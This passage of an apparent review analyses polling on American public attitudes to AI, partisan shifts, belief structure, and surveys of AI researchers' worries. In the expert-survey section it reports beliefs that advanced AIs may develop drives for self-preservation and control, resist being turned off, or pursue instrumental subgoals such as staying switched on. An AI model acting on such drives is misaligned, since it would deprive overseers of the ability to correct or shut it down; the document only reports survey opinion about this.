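Comparing results from different pollsters is a poor way to measure change. Between May 29 and June 1, 2026, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans told YouGov (2026) that AI was advancing too quickly. Comparing these figures with AP-NORC's suggests that the party gap grew from 5 points to 22 in four months, mostly because Republicans became less worried. Opinion could have shifted this way, since the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown in September and Trump resisted. But differences between the polls could also explain the entire change, because YouGov recruits volunteers for its panel, AP-NORC selects people at random, and their questions were not identical.

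The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked a probability panel the same questions in February–March and June–July 2026, and 93% of the first group took part again (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The share saying government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 77% to 80% among Democrats and from 53% to 58% among Republicans. The gap between the parties went from 24 points to 22, a change well within the margin of error. Opposition to new data centers in people's own areas rose much more, from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans, and that gap narrowed from 18 points to 15.

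The party gap seems to have reversed since late 2024. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans then had confidence in AI to act in the public interest, and that attitudes have since shifted along party lines. On most questions in 2026, Democrats are the more cautious party. The change of president is a more likely cause than a settled liberal or conservative outlook, which would be unlikely to produce such a quick reversal. Democrats now see a Republican administration in charge of AI policy.

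The Annenberg figures offer some support for this. Annenberg's regulation question is about the government's record, which gives Democrats a chance to criticize Trump. The parties were close when the same respondents were asked in the summer about AI's effect on the country over ten years, with 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expecting a negative one. The gap varied widely across specific effects. On the environment, 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected harm, consistent with older disputes about the environment. In the spring wave, 57% of each party expected AI to benefit medical research. Much of the party sorting on AI may come from the subjects and politicians associated with it.

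Some measures show almost no difference between the parties. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 for *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* and found that 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans considered AI very or extremely risky for society. As in 2022, they describe AI as an issue that is not polarized, although by "polarized" they mean divided by party.

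Americans have become more worried about AI overall. In April 2025, 44% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that this share reached 55% in March 2026, and it was 53% in Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey. Support for more regulation rose six points between December 2025 and October 2026, to 66%, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In that poll, 56% of independents supported more regulation, compared with 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats. The three groups fell in the same order on YouGov's question about pace. If left-right ideology alone explained these answers, independents should fall in the middle, so something else, perhaps a weaker interest in politics, is also affecting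 them.

### How much the large majorities mean

People easily agree with safeguards that sound reasonable. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 91% said it was important for the country to establish "guardrails" for AI, a word few people would oppose. Support for an off switch has the same problem, because respondents can favor one without knowing whether anyone can build a reliable one, what it would cost or who would control it.

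People agree less about the details. Only 1% of Annenberg's respondents were unsure whether the government had regulated AI too little, too much or about right, but 33% were unsure whether Washington or the states should take the lead. Voters in a December 2025 Fox News poll were split between oversight by the industry itself (28%), state governments (26%) and Congress (24%). Many people seem to have a real preference for caution but no settled opinion about how to carry it out, which is where Converse would expect to find non-attitudes.

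Still, people don't endorse every cautious statement. Eom and colleagues found that only about 27% agreed that creating AI is wrong whatever its benefits, while half disagreed. Most people also favor caution when a question offers a reasonable alternative. In a Rutgers poll, 59% favored strict regulation because of AI's risks, and 25% favored minimal regulation to promote innovation. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what AI companies should do, 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% chose to slow down.

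Wording has a large effect on how many people appear to be worried. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% said in February that AI is moving too quickly. *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026) describes an April Politico poll in which 44% said so, and YouGov got 71% in early May. Results vary even more on questions about human survival. Quinnipiac found 73% at least somewhat concerned about a threat to it, and Politico found 63% who saw a real possibility of destruction. But Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought extinction because of AI was likely. These results are compatible because people can worry about something they consider improbable, but whether most Americans "fear" extinction from AI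 depends on whether the word means worrying about it or thinking it likely.

Polls on superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than people at nearly everything, should be read with similar care. Shortly before the November 2026 midterm elections, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a survey of 1,000 registered voters by the communications firm Bryson Gillette. In the survey, 58% opposed companies building such systems and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over them. The survey supplied a definition, so some respondents were probably forming an opinion on the spot. Fewer people opposed superintelligence than supported an off switch, as one would expect if people are more willing to approve a precaution than to forbid a product.

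Several polls also come from organizations with a stake in the result, which can influence the findings without falsifying anything because they choose the questions. Bryson Gillette conducted its earlier survey, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The off-switch figures are from the AI Policy Institute, which advocates regulation. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) calls partisan differences negligible. That is accurate for the safeguards it asked about, but Reuters/Ipsos and Annenberg found gaps of about 20 points on regulation in general.

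The best reply to these objections is that AP-NORC, Pew, Annenberg and Quinnipiac, which have no obvious stake in the issue, used different samples and questions and all found the cautious side much larger than the opposing one. Even the 44% in Politico's April poll was the most common answer. It seems safe to say that most Americans lean toward caution, but the exact level of support for any particular policy is much less certain.

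### AI as a voting issue

Few voters treat AI as a priority. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, conducted for a group founded by Alex Bores, a congressional candidate the AI industry had opposed. Half said AI was moving too fast, and voters of both parties wanted the public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide its future. But AI came last among 13 issues they cared about, a result that is more credible because it was inconvenient for the sponsor. In Jain's poll, only 6% put AI among their two most important issues.

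Other questions make AI seem far more important. Harbath reports in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81% of voters called it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a plan for AI regulation and jobs. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% saw AI as a threat to American workers, compared with 74% for foreign competition and 60% for illegal immigration (International Business Times, *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules*, 2026). People can call any number of things important or threatening, whereas a ranking makes them weigh AI against concerns such as the price of food. Navigator found that more people now want the president and Congress to prioritize AI, though AI still ranks behind inflation and the economy.

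Because AI is a low priority, both parties have less incentive to take a clear position on it, and voters don't associate the issue with either party. AP-NORC found that 23% of respondents trust the Democrats more on AI, 21% trust the Republicans more and 39% trust neither. Only about half of each party's supporters said their side was better equipped to handle AI. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reports a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll from the same month.

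### What the percentages leave open

In AP-NORC's polling, 64% of people say AI is moving too fast and 80% call human control highly important. These overall percentages are compatible with a correlation (phi) between the two views anywhere from −0.38 to 0.67. At the low end, people worried about the pace would be less likely than others to prioritize human control. Breaking the figures down by party leaves the same uncertainty within each party.

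Party breakdowns can at least suggest whether a familiar ideological division extends to AI. In Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025), a poll from another advocacy group, 2,257 likely voters chose between two worries about regulating AI, and then between two about government regulation of business in general. The parties took opposite sides on business, with 61% of Republicans and 27% of Democrats choosing one of the answers. On AI, 62% of Republicans and 71% of Democrats took the same side. Many supporters of at least one party must therefore see AI as a different case, and their general view of regulation, one of the main components of left-right ideology, was a poor guide to their view of AI.

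Jain also reports that a quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not rank AI among their top two issues. Since 27% thought it likely in total, only about 2% of voters held that belief and also prioritized AI. Voters who expected extinction were therefore hardly more likely than others to prioritize AI (about 7% versus 5%). The correlation between the two answers (phi) is roughly 0.04, though rounding in the published numbers could shift it by about 0.1 either way. The highest phi possible with these toplines is 0.42, so the small number of people who chose AI does not fully explain the weak correlation. Jain's explanation is that the danger remains theoretical for people until they see effects in their own lives.

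## Surveys of how the public's AI beliefs fit together

Researchers need each respondent's answers, not just the overall poll percentages, to find out whether people's opinions on one AI question predict their opinions on others. Several groups have analyzed such answers since 2021, mostly in the United States. They generally find that left-right ideology predicts little of what people think about AI. It is less clear whether some other outlook organizes these opinions.

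### How much ideology explains

The clearest test compares views of AI with views of a subject that already divides left and right. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) asked American adults in a national probability panel to rate climate scientists, scientists in general and AI scientists on the same 13 questions, using a scale from 1 to 5. The questions covered, for example, whether the scientists are competent, share the respondent's values, cut corners or create unintended consequences.

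| Scientists rated | Date | Survey sample | Variance explained by ideology | Liberal-conservative gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | November 2023 | 1,538 | 31% | 1.32 |
| In general | February 2024 | 1,555 | 20% | 0.85 |
| In general | February 2025 | 1,716 | 17% | 0.85 |
| AI | February 2024 | 1,555 | 7% | 0.48 |
| AI | February 2025 | 1,716 | 2% | 0.28 |

Liberals rated all three kinds of scientist higher than conservatives did, but the correlation with ideology was about .56 for climate scientists and only .14 for AI scientists in 2025. Measurement error cannot account for a difference this large. Walter and colleagues report reliabilities from 0.60 to 0.95, and even if the AI ratings had the lowest of these, correcting for it would only raise the share of variance in those ratings that ideology explains from 2% to about 3%. People also disagreed about AI scientists roughly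 as much as about scientists in general, judging by the standard errors of the average ratings, which grow with the spread of answers.

Ideology also helped predict support for federal funding of climate science and of science in general, but not of AI research. Adding news habits to ideology raised the variance explained from 31% to 49% for climate scientists and, in 2025, from 17% to 38% for scientists in general, but only from 2% to 7% for AI scientists. The weak link between ideology and views of AI is surprising if people adopt their side's opinions as a package, because media coverage of AI already differed by political leaning. Defense One's *AI has a political problem* (2023) reports a study in which left-leaning American outlets were more skeptical of AI than right-leaning ones. Liberals nevertheless viewed AI scientists more favorably than conservatives did.

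These are opinions about scientists, though, and a person can trust AI researchers while fearing what they might build. Part of the small gap may reflect views of scientists in general. In an October 2025 survey for the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Eom and colleagues (2026) found that trust in scientists to keep the public's interests in mind differed by party. Walter and colleagues' closest question to the subject of danger was about unintended consequences, and AI scientists got their worst rating on it in both years (2.26 and 2.33). They report the effect of ideology only on the overall rating, so the gap between liberals and conservatives on that question could be larger or smaller.

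### Beliefs about who gains and who loses

A second large study appears to reach the opposite conclusion. For *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,025 Americans and 3,031 Canadians in November 2023. Respondents watched a short video about ChatGPT and then considered a company that adopts such technology. They predicted the effects on the company's profits, on the demand for its products and their quality and price, and on skills, wages, jobs and inequality among its workers. Latent class analysis of these eight answers sorted the 5,027 people with complete data into four groups.

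| Class | Share | What members expect from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Substituters | 37.5% | Companies profit, while workers lose jobs and wages and consumers get worse products at higher prices |
| Complementers | 33.5% | Workers become better at their jobs and products improve, though prices rise and hiring falls |
| Uncertains | 17% | Don't know |
| Skeptics | 12% | Little change of any kind |

Substituters were more likely to be female, middle-aged, white and rural. Complementers were more likely to be male, young, urban and university-educated, and Black respondents were more likely than white ones to be complementers.

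Respondents could then choose up to three of ten policies. Regulating AI and retraining workers were the most popular overall. Substituters were more likely than Complementers to choose regulating or taxing AI and reducing immigration, whereas Complementers more often chose education and retraining. These differences look like a division between people who want to protect existing jobs and people who want to prepare workers for new ones. Trade restrictions do not fit this pattern, because Complementers were more likely to choose them. If Substituters were protectionist in general, they should have chosen trade restrictions more often, although the limit of three choices may have led some of them to choose reducing immigration instead.

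In the United States, Substituters and Skeptics were more likely than Complementers to have voted for Donald Trump in 2020 and less likely to have voted for Joe Biden. In Canada, Substituters were less likely than Complementers to have voted for the governing Liberals in 2021 and more likely to have voted for the New Democrats, a left-wing party with close ties to unions. The Substituters' belief about AI thus went with the right in one country and the left in the other, which suggests that it is not inherently left-wing or right-wing. People cast these votes before ChatGPT existed, so their views of it cannot have influenced how they voted. Education and place of residence, which differ between the classes, may account for part of the connection between belief and vote.

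Borwein and colleagues conclude that divisions over AI are already present and "primed for exploitation" by politicians, while Walter and colleagues conclude that AI has not yet become politicized. These claims are compatible because the first is a forecast about what politicians could do with people's beliefs about jobs and prices, and the second is based on how far ideology already predicts people's views of scientists. The studies also used different standards. Borwein and colleagues tested whether the classes differed in how they had voted, but a reliable difference is not evidence of strong constraint. In a sample of thousands, a difference can be statistically reliable and still be almost useless for predicting anyone's vote. Suppose, with invented figures, that 55% of Complementers and 45% of Substituters had voted for Biden. With about 1,700 Americans in the two classes, this difference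 would be very unlikely to be due to chance. But if the classes were equal in size, the correlation between class and vote would be only .10, and class would explain 1% of the variance in votes.

The American results also agree on which side is more positive. Biden voters were more hopeful about AI's economic effects in late 2023, and liberals thought better of AI scientists a few months later. By February 2025, shortly after Trump returned to office, the gap in views of AI scientists had shrunk by almost half. Borwein and colleagues warn that the link between party and AI is "far from settled", because the Trump administration has since allied itself with large AI companies.

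### A relationship that changed direction

*Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (Castelo and Ward, 2021), an earlier set of studies, seemed to show that conservatives are wary of AI by temperament. The first study recruited 400 people on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They read about AI's benefits and dangers, including the possibility that it could develop its own goals and hurt humans. Socially conservative respondents were less comfortable with AI for diagnosing diseases, for driving cars and in general, but conservatism alone explained only 1 to 4% of the variance in comfort. Conservatism had no clear relationship with how risky people considered AI in general. That question, asked straight after a passage on AI turning against humans, was the closest the studies came to asking about catastrophic risk.

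In the second study, 417 people said how much they would trust AI with 27 tasks, ranging from evaluating jokes to flying planes. Conservatives were slightly less trusting when the task had serious consequences, but not otherwise. In a third study, of 502 people, conservatives saw more risk than liberals in an AI that drives a car, but not in one that recommends music. Castelo and Ward attributed these results to conservatives being more sensitive to threats. They then tried twice to win conservatives over to medical AI with arguments about purity, tradition and patriotism, but neither attempt worked.

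They also acknowledged a rival explanation, that conservatives might dislike AI companies, which had a liberal reputation, rather than the technology itself. A deep-seated sensitivity to threats should keep conservatives warier of AI whatever happens in politics, but dislike of the companies could fade if the companies changed political sides.

Later evidence favors the political account. For *Trends in perception of generative AI in healthcare by US adult demographics* (2026), Rader, Gertz and colleagues surveyed about 3,100 American adults in May 2023 and again, with a new sample, in November 2025. Comfort with AI-led primary care fell by 9 points among Democrats and rose by 5 among Republicans. The parties also moved apart on AI-led therapy, on whether AI diagnoses better than clinicians and on whether it is better at avoiding bias. Democrats had the more favorable view in 2023 and Republicans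 did in 2025, while comfort in the whole sample hardly changed. Both samples were online volunteers, and because they were different people, some of the shift could come from changes in who calls themselves a Democrat or a Republican. Still, the shift matches the reversal in national polls described earlier, and a stable personality trait would be unlikely to cause either.

In Britain, the right views AI more favorably than the left. Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), in *BSA 42*, asked about the benefits and concerns of eight uses of AI and subtracted the concern score from the benefit score, giving a scale from −3 to +3. The most right-wing third of respondents had a higher average than the most left-wing third on seven of the eight uses. The difference was 0.1 for detecting cancer, but 0.7 for facial recognition in policing and 0.8 for deciding who is eligible for welfare. The left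 and right argued about policing and welfare long before they argued about AI, so these larger differences may reflect views of the police and the welfare state more than views of AI.

The eighth use was driverless cars, which people on the left and right rated the same. Sippy and colleagues also measured a second political dimension, from libertarian to authoritarian, and authoritarians rated driverless cars 0.5 points lower than libertarians did. This makes the British results easier to reconcile with those of Castelo and Ward, who mostly measured social conservatism and found its largest effect on comfort with driverless cars. But authoritarians rated facial recognition 0.9 points higher than libertarians did, so they have no general aversion to AI, even for tasks with serious consequences. Support for regulation was equally high on the left and the right. Wen and Chen, in *Understanding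 public perceptions of revolutionary technology*, likewise found that ideology made little difference to how 502 people in Taiwan saw the benefits of AI, though this was not a national sample.

Castelo and Ward's finding is best read as a small effect for certain tasks, measured when technology companies looked like allies of the left. It doesn't show that conservatives generally fear AI.

### People without an answer

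The Uncertains, who made up 17% of the sample in the American and Canadian survey, are some of the best evidence on how many people have no settled beliefs about AI. They mostly answered "don't know" when asked about companies, consumers and workers, although they had just watched a video explaining the technology. They were more likely than others to be older women with little education and low incomes. This is roughly what Converse would have expected, since less education usually goes with less political information.

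The true share without settled beliefs could be larger than 17%. Borwein and colleagues dropped people who rushed through the questions or failed attention checks, many of whom were probably answering at random. Some of the Skeptics, who expected no change in almost anything, may also have picked "no change" as a safe answer. The respondents came from YouGov's volunteer panel, and the researchers did not weight the results to match the population, so the figure is at best a rough estimate for the two countries.

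The 17% figure may also overstate the problem. Predicting what AI will do to wages and prices is hard for anyone, and a thoughtful person might well say "don't know". Strictly speaking, that answer is not a non-attitude, because the respondent has declined to invent an opinion. The policy question is more revealing. Regulation of AI was among the two most popular choices in every class, so many people supported it without any definite idea of what AI would do to the economy. Some of them were perhaps choosing whatever sounded sensible. Others may have thought that not knowing what a technology will do is a good reason to regulate it. Either way, they resemble the people in Converse's account who know "what goes with what" but not why.

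### Degrees of worry and kinds of outlook

*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) examines how people's opinions about AI predict each other, whereas most of the studies so far test whether politics predicts those opinions. It uses Pew Research Center's August 2024 survey of a national probability panel, with 5,255 usable respondents. Six questions asked how concerned people were about bias, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, loss of human connection and loss of jobs. Three more asked whether they were excited or concerned about AI overall, whether they trusted it with important decisions and whether regulation had gone far enough.

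The researchers measured the links with Cramér's V, which is similar to phi but can handle more than two answers and runs from 0 to 1. Among the six concerns it ranged from .33 to .45, averaging .37, so people who worried about one harm tended to worry about the others too, even when the harms were as different as impersonation and unemployment. But the average between these concerns and the view on regulation was only .13, so knowing how worried someone was would not have helped much in guessing whether they wanted more regulation.

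In the United States, left-right ideology may even weaken the link between worry about AI and support for regulating it. Sippy and colleagues cite *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2022) as part of the evidence that American conservatives tend to see AI as risky but oppose government oversight. But ideology affects views of AI so little that this could explain only a little of the weak connection. The "not sure" option probably matters more. For example, about a third of the people with moderate worries did not know whether regulation had gone far enough.

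Rafe and colleagues sorted respondents into four classes:

- Concerned Pragmatists (42.8%) were mostly "very concerned" about each of the six harms, and 65% of them thought regulation had not gone far enough.
- Extreme Alarm (29.1%) were mostly "extremely concerned" about everything. Even so, only 67% thought regulation had not gone far enough, hardly more than among the Pragmatists.
- Moderate Skeptics (17.5%) were typically "somewhat concerned", and 44% wanted regulation to go further.
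- AI Ambivalent (10.6%) gave widely scattered answers, with the least concern and the most trust in AI.

The results don't fully support the researchers' interpretation that Americans have qualitatively different outlooks on AI, not just different levels of worry. On the six concerns, the classes run in order from calm to alarmed, so they could be levels on a single scale. The fit kept improving as the researchers added classes, up to seven, the most they tried. Within the four classes, answers were still related for 26 of the 36 pairs of questions, so the classes did not account for all of the structure.

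Answers to a question about whether AI or humans drive better are stronger evidence that the classes differ in kind. Moderate Skeptics had the lowest opinion of AI drivers, lower even than the Extreme Alarm class. People can evidently be very worried about AI and still think it competent, as safety advocates often do.

In *Whose AI?*, Bao, Krause and colleagues (2022) found more distinct groups because they asked about benefits as well as risks. They divided a representative sample of 2,700 Americans into five segments, whose sizes Rafe and colleagues report.

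| Segment | Share | View of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 33.3% | Risks outweigh benefits |
| Ambivalent | 28.5% | High risks and high benefits |
| Tepid | 24.0% | Slightly more benefits than risks |
| Ambiguous | 7.5% | Moderate risks and benefits |
| Indifferent | 6.6% | Low risks and low benefits |

The ambivalent and the indifferent could both land in the middle of a scale from "more harm than good" to "more good than harm", even though the ambivalent expect AI to matter a great deal and the indifferent don't. Describing these views therefore takes at least two dimensions, which a poll combines into one if it asks only whether AI will do more harm than good. The data are from 2020, before most people had used a chatbot, and the proportions have probably changed since.

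### Structure that left-right does not capture

Party and ideology did little to separate the classes found by Rafe and colleagues. They tried to predict class membership from ten characteristics, including age, gender, education, party and ideology, and got a pseudo-R² of 0.025, where 0 means the predictors don't help at all. Republicans had 20% higher odds than Democrats of being in the Extreme Alarm class rather than the Concerned Pragmatists, roughly the difference between a 45% and a 40% chance. The researchers also report that liberals were slightly more likely than conservatives to be extremely alarmed, which seems to contradict the result for party. But they describe their ideology scale as running in opposite directions in their variable list and their results, so the contradiction may be a coding error.

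When the researchers analyzed Republicans and Democrats separately, they found much the same four classes in each party. The two sets of profiles scored 0.96 overall on a similarity measure where 1 means identical, though the weakest match scored 0.79, below the researchers' threshold of 0.85. This is close to the situation described earlier, in which opinions are connected but split the same way within each party. Tech Policy Press likewise describes five groups of Californians whose views of AI did not follow party, age or income.

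A German study examined a fear closer to catastrophe, that AI would become uncontrollable. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) built a belief network from a June 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people. Voting intention did not help predict this fear, but other beliefs about AI did. Among people who strongly disagreed that AI would make everyday life easier, 64% strongly feared losing control of it, compared with 23% of those who strongly agreed. The fear was also much more common among people who expected AI to spread misinformation.

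Politics was more closely related to people's views on policy. About 94% of left-wing voters, 88% of right-wing voters and 84% of everyone else wanted legal requirements for AI. Cremaschi and colleagues put the share of variance explained by voting intention at 13.4%, but these percentages imply that it accounts for at most about 3% of the variation in individual answers. Because 90% of the sample was in favor, there was little disagreement to explain. Voting intention was directly connected to support for regulation among people who considered AI a risk, but not among those who saw it as an opportunity.

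A general sense that the world is dangerous may connect people's worries about AI. In the American data, people in the Extreme Alarm class also considered speeding, drunk driving and phone use at the wheel more serious problems in their communities than the AI Ambivalent did. Rafe and colleagues interpret this as a worldview that affects how people see many different hazards. Alternatively, some respondents may give strong answers to any question about a problem, since strong answers to all six AI questions indicated concern. Researchers could separate the two explanations by adding reassuring statements about AI and checking whether worried people reject them. The German survey included one such statement, about AI making life easier, and people who rejected it were more fearful, which suggests that at least part of the pattern reflects more than a habit of giving strong answers.

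The public's opinions about AI therefore have some structure, but it is limited. In both American parties, people who worry more about one harm from AI tend to worry more about quite different ones, while their expectations of benefit are partly independent of their worry. Left-right ideology accounts for very little of this, and the party that worries more has changed within a few years. Converse's theory fits the weak links that these opinions have to party and ideology, and the weak link between worry and views on regulation. It fits the worries themselves less well, because they are more closely connected than one would expect if most people had never thought about AI.

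## Surveys of AI researchers

Most surveys of AI researchers can't test Converse's prediction that their opinions about AI are more closely connected than the public's, because they ask for forecasts or worries and report the answers one question at a time. The most direct test is a small one. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts about nine beliefs and examined which ones went together. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.)

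### Tools or agents

Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% responded. Most of those he invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He also emailed about 100 doctoral students, some 20 professional contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship program that funded his work. He used a language model to extract objections from 42 interviews in which AI experts had responded to arguments about existential risk. He then turned the top nine objections into statements for respondents to rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). He defined AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

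| Statement | All who agree | Safety researchers (average) | Academics (average) | Industry staff (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs, now or in future, may have welfare that matters | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
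| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

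The "AI as controllable tool" perspective, as Field calls it, combined the beliefs that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. The "AI as uncontrollable agent" perspective combined the beliefs that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Preferences about when to build AGI followed the same pattern. Experts who wanted AGI soon agreed more strongly that people can always turn AIs off (an average rating of 3.4) than those who never wanted anyone to build AGI (1.8). The belief that AIs might have welfare of their own was largely unrelated to the other responses.

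Field counted two beliefs as linked if their correlation was at least .25 and statistically significant at the 5% level. A correlation of .25 is modest, since it means one belief explains only about 6% of the variance in the other. But chance can't account for the clusters, because if the nine statements were all unrelated, fewer than one of their 36 pairs would be expected to pass on average.

So the experts' beliefs have some constraint. It is much less certain that the experts divide into two camps, as Field suggests in his summary, because he grouped beliefs and not people. A method such as latent class analysis would have tested that claim better. The answers also look unpolarized. On whether catastrophic risks are overstated, the standard deviation was 1.19. It would have been 1.41 if answers had been spread evenly along the scale, and 2 if half the experts had chosen each extreme.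 Since 43% agreed that the risks are overstated and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% agreed with both.

The two clusters could be opposite ends of one scale. Field's rule, as he states it, counts only positive correlations, so a strong negative correlation between a "tool" belief and an "agent" belief would not appear as a link. People who tend to agree with any statement would also make the clusters look more separate than they are, since the three tool statements are all reassuring and the two agent statements both express worry.

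### Seven safety researchers

The largest differences in the table are between safety researchers and everyone else. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one seventh, so there were almost certainly seven of them. By the same reasoning, there were about 55 academics and 14 industry staff.

On whether catastrophic risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57 and the other two groups averaged 3.27 and 3.57. These averages imply that occupation explains about a fifth of the variance, nearly all of it due to the safety researchers. Between academics and industry staff, occupation explains only about 1%, and the 0.3-point gap could easily be chance.

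A few people with distinctive answers can also create correlations. Suppose that, among the academics and industry staff, views on whether risks are overstated were unrelated to views on the off switch. Adding the seven safety researchers, who firmly rejected both statements, would still produce a correlation of about .15, more than half of Field's threshold. Field recruited most of the seven through a single fellowship, where they had probably read and discussed much of the same material. Converse thought most belief systems spread this way, but the shared background makes these seven a poor guide to what a larger group of safety researchers would have said.

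Self-selection could have affected the rest of the sample too. Field points out that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond and skeptics less likely. He compared the occupations separately, but this does not remove the bias within each one.

### Knowledge and the reading experiment

Field also asked how well people knew certain terms from AI safety research. Sixty-three percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. The term means that AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Experts more familiar with it were somewhat less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −.23). Of the experts who knew at least a fair amount about "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI as it becomes more capable than people, 15% thought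 people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research. That may be right, but worried people also have more reason to read about safety research, and its terms belong to one side's vocabulary, so knowing them may partly reflect whom a researcher talks to. Converse would have expected opinions to be more closely connected among the experts who knew more, but Field does not report whether they were.

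His experiment tested more directly whether reading arguments changes minds. He randomly assigned each expert one of four short passages. Three were warnings: prominent AI researcher Stuart Russell's summary of the fear of misaligned AI, an older essay by Bill Joy on several dangerous technologies, and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a WIRED article about AI that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Participants then rated the nine statements again.

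They became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was not statistically significant, and it was similar whichever passage they had read. Russell's excerpt was the best received. Field sees the small effect as support for the idea that experts have stable and coherent worldviews, but the support is weak. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per passage, and each spent only a few minutes on it, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. The result is also some evidence against his suggestion that unfamiliarity causes skepticism, although reading a short excerpt does not make someone familiar with a field.

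### What researchers worry about most

Field built his statements from objections to AI safety arguments, so they barely cover other concerns. One respondent wrote that the most pressing current risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". That view fits neither cluster, but a much larger survey suggests that it is more typical than fear of a rogue machine.

For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 people who had written AI-related papers to take a survey in June and July 2024. They analyzed 4,260 responses from around the world, 77% of them from people in universities and research organizations. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey; the final analysis includes 4.3% of those invited.

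Researchers answered the survey question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words, and the team sorted 3,718 of their answers into 51 categories. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% named existential risk. Another 4.0% mentioned keeping AI aligned with human values or under control, and 1.0% mentioned human disempowerment. Because an answer could fall into up to three categories, fears of catastrophe, broadly defined to include all three of these concerns, appeared in at most 8.4% of answers.

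O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most researchers see AI as a "normal" technology whose main dangers come from how people use it. The survey question can't fully support that conclusion because it measures priorities. A researcher who sees a 10% chance of human extinction may still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. But the answers are evidence against the idea that AI researchers in general are preoccupied with the dispute between safety advocates and accelerationists.

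The survey also asked whether AGI is inevitable, without defining it. Of the respondents, 51% agreed and 24% disagreed. Those who agreed were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, and they saw more benefits than risks overall, according to Tech Brew's (2025) coverage of the first results. Yet they were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% versus 1%). Those who did not believe in AGI were more likely to worry about hype (10% versus 2%).

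Researchers who believed in AGI tended to be both keener on speed and more worried about catastrophe. This doesn't fit a single scale from caution to acceleration, on which people who are keener on speed should be less worried. It doesn't mean that the same individuals wanted speed and feared extinction, because 95% of the believers named a worry other than extinction. More likely, expecting AGI makes both the potential benefits and the potential harms seem larger, so the believers include the keenest enthusiasts and the most frightened critics.

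Opinion therefore seems to divide over at least two separate questions: whether AI will become extremely powerful, and whether people could control it if it did. Accelerationists typically answer yes to both, while safety advocates answer yes to the first but doubt the second. People who regard AI as an ordinary technology doubt the first, so the second seems remote to them. Field's results also fit this account, since the safety researchers he surveyed were both the most worried group and the most inclined to believe that existing methods can produce AGI.

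Type of employer made little difference to most answers in the larger survey. Industry researchers were more likely than academics to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and 7% of them named hype as their main worry, compared with 4% of academics. But similar shares of industry researchers (43%) and academics (47%) wanted AI companies to train models only on text and images they had explicit permission to use. These results give little support to the common view that professors are cautious about AI and companies are reckless, although the survey didn't single out the few companies building the most advanced models.

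### The AI Impacts surveys

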